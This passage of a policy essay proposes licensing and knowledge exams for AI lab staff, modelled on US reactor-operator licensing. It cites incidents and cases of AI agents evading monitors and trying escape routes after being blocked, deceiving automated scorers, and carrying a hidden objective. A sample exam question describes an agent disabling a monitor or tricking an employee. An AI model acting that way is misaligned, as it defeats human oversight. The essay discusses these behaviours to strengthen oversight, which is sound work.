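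Axios also reports that Amodei has wondered whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. The question about worthless shares has become less hypothetical since the company's stock market listing, which created hundreds of millionaires, according to Fore (2026) in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down*. Amodei says the company has turned away very talented people because they lacked other qualities it wanted (Moneycontrol's *Anthropic News* (2026)).

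However, someone can have good values without understanding the danger. A candidate might sincerely be willing to lose a fortune for safety and still have no idea why an agent would avoid a monitor. The question about shares is meant to identify people who would act on the danger at their own expense, but a candidate can promise that in an interview without giving anything up.

### Courses and review boards

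Compulsory training would be the easiest condition to accept and also the weakest, because it would exclude nobody. American nuclear plants use a stricter method than a typical company course. They analyse the job, list what a trainee should be able to do, teach it, check that each trainee has mastered it, and revise the course when trained staff do badly at work. An AI company could start with the on-call engineer who has to decide in the middle of the night whether to stop a test, and list what that engineer needs to know.

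Review boards examine projects rather than people. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), Yampolskiy and Fox proposed boards like those that review medical research. AI experts with training in the ethical questions would read each proposal and decide whether it could lead to AGI. If it could, the board could impose measures ranging from supervision to a complete ban. *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019) bases its proposal mainly on the biosafety committees that oversee risky biology research in American laboratories.

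A board needs only a handful of people who understand the danger, far fewer than universal screening would require. But the 2012 proposal relies on separating narrow AI, such as a spellchecker, from research that might lead to AGI. Every frontier model now falls on the AGI side of that line, so a board would have to judge individual experiments, such as whether to give 1,200 agents access to shared servers. Fitzgerald and colleagues saw an important role for boards at academic projects, but universities no longer build the most capable models, so boards would also have to cover companies.

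### How reactor operators earn a licence

The United States has licensed nuclear reactor operators for decades. Under the current rules, *Part 55—Operators' Licenses* in the online federal regulations (eCFR), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses both the operators who handle the controls and the senior operators who direct them.

A candidate first trains at the plant, has a medical examination, and makes at least five significant changes to the reactor's power or reactivity, either on the reactor or on a simulator of it. The written exam covers 14 subjects, including the physics of fission, the ways safety systems can fail, and emergency procedures. Senior operators also answer questions on seven more, such as how to assess the plant's condition and choose the right procedure when something goes wrong.

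The operating test takes place on a walk through the plant and usually in a simulator. Candidates have to recognise and respond to alarms, work as part of a control-room team, and know whether they are responsible for activating the emergency plan. People who fail can apply again after two months. The wait is six months after a second failure and two years after each later one.

A licence covers one plant and lasts for up to six years. The holder has to work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every three months, or else spend 40 hours under supervision before returning to the controls. Operators requalify through back-to-back training programmes, each lasting up to two years and including a written exam. Every year they also take an operating test and rehearse accidents such as a loss of coolant.

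The licensing exam for reactor operators does not test whether candidates expect an accident. A candidate who thinks a meltdown is practically impossible can still get a licence, provided she can explain how one would happen and knows what to do if it does.

Licences don't guarantee safety. The operators on duty at Three Mile Island were licensed, but had trained only for expected faults. Regulators later required much more practice on simulators.

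### What an AI operator could be tested on

No country seems to license individuals to work on frontier AI. The right-hand column of the table suggests what a licence for people who run risky AI tests could require today.

| | Reactor operators | AI operators |
|---|---|---|
| Written exam | Reactor physics, safety systems, emergency procedures | How training can reward cheating, why an agent might avoid a monitor, which safeguards a test version lacks |
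| Operating test | Faults on a simulator | Replays of real incidents, mixed with harmless alerts |
| What the licence covers | One plant | One company's testing system and one family of models |
| Requalification | Written exam at least every two years, operating test every year | A drill every few months, and a new exam when a model gains important abilities |

The alert of June 27 at OpenAI would make a good operating test. A candidate would see the unusual network activity, look through the agents' files, and decide whether to stop the run and whom to tell. The test would also need to include harmless alerts, because otherwise a candidate could pass by stopping every run. An examiner could also mention that stopping will delay a product launch, to see whether the candidate gives in.

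A realistic simulator would be hard to build. A nuclear simulator has to respond as the real plant would with its latest load of fuel, but nobody knows how an unreleased AI model will behave. Operators who practised only on old incidents might be as badly prepared for a new one as the crew at Three Mile Island was.

Few people at an AI company would need such a licence. The NRC's *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* gives NRC staff guidance on exams tailored to each operating role. An AI scheme could likewise set one exam for engineers who run dangerous tests and another for managers who approve them, while exempting accountants.

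Licensing people is different from licensing companies or models. The NRC also licenses the company that runs a reactor, and it can certify the reactor's design. In 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful models, not the people who build them. A well-trained operator can't make up for a company that has no monitoring. Individual licences would also leave competition between companies unchanged, and that competition can push even well-informed teams into taking large risks.

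### The case for a condition

Most of the people who would suffer from a serious AI accident have no say in how a company runs its tests. Society already requires pilots and surgeons to prove what they know before they put strangers at risk, and some AI staff could do far more damage than either. Rules can't adequately replace understanding, because AI systems keep doing things that the people who wrote the rules didn't foresee. An engineer who had been examined on why an agent would look for a way out might have expected OpenAI's agents to try again in July, after responders blocked their first route.

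Training and exams would take a modest amount of staff time. If 200 people at a company each spent 40 hours a year on them, the total would be 8,000 hours, or the working time of four or five full-time employees. OpenAI already spends much more on monitoring.

An exam also largely avoids the base-rate problem that makes vetting so inaccurate, because ignorance of how AI can fail is probably much more common than spying. Mistakes also do less harm, since someone who wrongly fails can study and try again, while an innocent person whom a company suspects of spying may lose a career.

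### Two sample questions

Everything in this case depends on what the exam asks. A question that tests knowledge might read:

> An AI agent has to tidy a company's files by morning. A monitor pauses the agent whenever it opens a protected folder. Explain why the agent might disable the monitor, suggest a safeguard, and describe how that safeguard could fail.

A good answer would apply the coffee argument from the first section, since a paused agent can't finish its job. The candidate might suggest running the monitor on a computer the agent can't reach, and add that the agent could still trick an employee into switching the monitor off. Thorstad could get full marks even though he doubts that such behaviour will lead to catastrophe. Someone who is terrified of AI but knows about it only from films would probably fail.

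A question that tests belief might read:

> How likely is it that advanced AI will cause human extinction or something equally bad?

Nobody knows how likely advanced AI is to lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction, so a company couldn't mark an applicant's estimate right or wrong. If it required an estimate of at least 10%, it would reject about half of the AI researchers in the survey by Grace and colleagues.

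The questions also differ in that a candidate who crams for the first has to learn how the failure works, which is what the examiner wanted, whereas anyone can learn to answer "20%" to the other question in a few seconds without understanding any more about AI.

A knowledge test does have an important limit, because someone could get full marks and approve a dangerous run the next day.

### Objections and replies

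**Candidates can learn the right answers.** A small industry already coaches people for Anthropic's interviews. Bloomberg mentioned a price of $4,600, and IGotAnOffer, a coaching firm, offers 14 practice questions on Anthropic's seven values, with examples of what a strong answer should show. Honesty may count against a candidate. Axios quotes an anonymous applicant who admitted they would be unhappy if their shares became worthless, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer.

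Suppose 300 of 1,000 applicants sincerely put safety first, and 90% of them give the answer the interviewer wants. If 30% of the other 700 also give it, 56% of those who pass are sincere. If coaching raises that 30% to 80%, only about 33% of those who pass are sincere. That is close to the 30% of all applicants who are sincere, so the interview is almost useless. These numbers are invented, but any interview about values has the weakness that insincere applicants can learn the expected answers.

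Knowledge exams and drills are harder to fake, though people can still cheat. The newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer surveyed 63 technical interviewers, and 81% of those at large technology companies had suspected candidates of secretly using AI. Anthropic bans AI from its interviews. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission advises that an instructor who knowingly supplies new questions for a reactor operator exam should sign a security agreement, and exams for AI workers would need similar precautions.

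**Experts disagree about the right answers**, mostly about how likely a catastrophe is and how hard it will be to prevent. They disagree much less about failures that have already happened, such as agents deceiving an automated scorer, and most of an exam could cover those. On disputed points, an examiner could ask for the best argument on each side. The exam probably shouldn't include a question if only one side would accept its expected answer.

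**Screening for belief makes everyone think alike.** Anthropic may already have this problem. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Amodei addresses the staff in essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks jokingly known as "Dario Vision Quests", and that The Washington Post thought these had established "a constellation of beliefs". A company that hired only people who shared those beliefs would lose the informed sceptics who might notice that a warning was false or that a popular safety method didn't work.

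In Anthropic's defence, Huxiu reports that candidates gain a lot of credit for challenging the company with good arguments. This defence holds if they can also gain credit for arguing that the danger is exaggerated, but a company might welcome criticism of its strategy and still reject anyone who doubts its main reason for existing. A test of knowledge would not exclude people for having those doubts.

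**Established companies would control who enters the field.** If only companies with frontier models could train candidates, a new company would have to hire its licensed staff from competitors. The nuclear system has a similar problem, because nobody can take the exam unless a plant asks the NRC to test them. A nuclear licence also ends when its holder leaves the plant. If AI licences worked the same way, a company could end a critic's right to do such work anywhere by firing them, and AI researchers have lost their jobs in disputes over safety. An AI licence would be fairer if the general part stayed with the person and only the part about a company's own systems expired.

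Established companies might also write the exams to suit themselves. Travers (1998), in *Final Rule -- Requirements for Initial Operator Licensing Examinations*, asked the NRC to let nuclear plants prepare their own exams after a trial went well, and the rules have allowed it since 1999. But the NRC has to approve each exam, and it still writes at least four a year for commercial plants, according to the NRC's *Final 2025 Supporting Statement 10 CFR Part 55 Operators' Licenses* (2025). This works because the NRC employs people who understand reactors. An AI regulator would need people who understand AI, and it would have to compete for them with companies that pay far more.

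**Employment law may forbid this condition.** American employers can usually reject people for their opinions, but federal law protects religious belief, including moral convictions held as strongly as a religion. California forbids employers to control their employees' politics, and a view about AI risk may be hard to separate from a view about AI regulation. A British tribunal ruled in 2009 that a belief in man-made climate change could qualify for legal protection, so a firm belief about AI might too. A government licence that depended on an opinion would probably violate the US Constitution.

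Knowledge tests are easier to defend in court, but they can still be unlawful. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1971 that an employer can't use a test that excludes far more black applicants than white ones unless the test relates to the job. So an AI company would be wise to base its exam on a careful analysis of the work, as nuclear plants do.

### Can leaders recognise understanding in others?

Yudkowsky has pointed out that, before any test exists, leaders who lack a deep understanding of alignment can't tell who has it, so they can't hire for it. For example, a chief executive without this understanding might interview two candidates for head of safety. Both have read the important papers and speak fluently about them, but only one could spot a new way for the company's monitoring to fail. The chief executive can't tell which one, and may choose the more reassuring candidate, who then hires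 the rest of the team.

In *Great Hackers* (2004), the programmer and investor Paul Graham described the same problem in product design and called it the design paradox. He wrote that a manager without good taste can't recognise a good designer, and that prizes and past jobs are poor guides because they depend heavily on fashion and connections. Graham thought even excellent programmers couldn't identify each other from a conversation or a résumé. The only way he knew to judge them was to work with them on something.

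MIRI tried something like that. In the comments under Yudkowsky's post, Bensinger wrote that MIRI needed executives who could understand the hopeful part of a research idea with little help and then run the project alone. He thought the best way for them to get hired was to prove themselves on a project MIRI had already announced. This works only if the people judging the project have the understanding they are looking for. MIRI's critics would say its staff have never shown that they do, and because of the selection problem, an outsider can't settle the argument.

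Outside examiners could help a company whose leaders recognize that they don't know enough. But the leaders would still have to choose the examiners, and could easily pick people who tell them what they want to hear. A regulator could choose instead, although its own leaders might have the same difficulty.

Track records are easier for a non-expert to check. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can waive its exams for someone who has recently operated a comparable reactor competently and safely. But in AI, a clean record may only mean that the person never faced a difficult situation, and there may be no record when someone prevents an accident.

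A better record would come from problems with known answers. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it, and three succeeded. A chief executive who knew nothing about alignment could have seen from that result which teams were good at finding such flaws. Companies could regularly hide faults in their models or monitoring systems and record who finds them.

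Yudkowsky would probably reply that finding a planted fault in today's models doesn't show that someone could anticipate how a much more intelligent system would fail. This objection is serious when a company is choosing who decides whether to build such a system. It matters less for an on-call engineer, who mainly needs to recognise what current models do.
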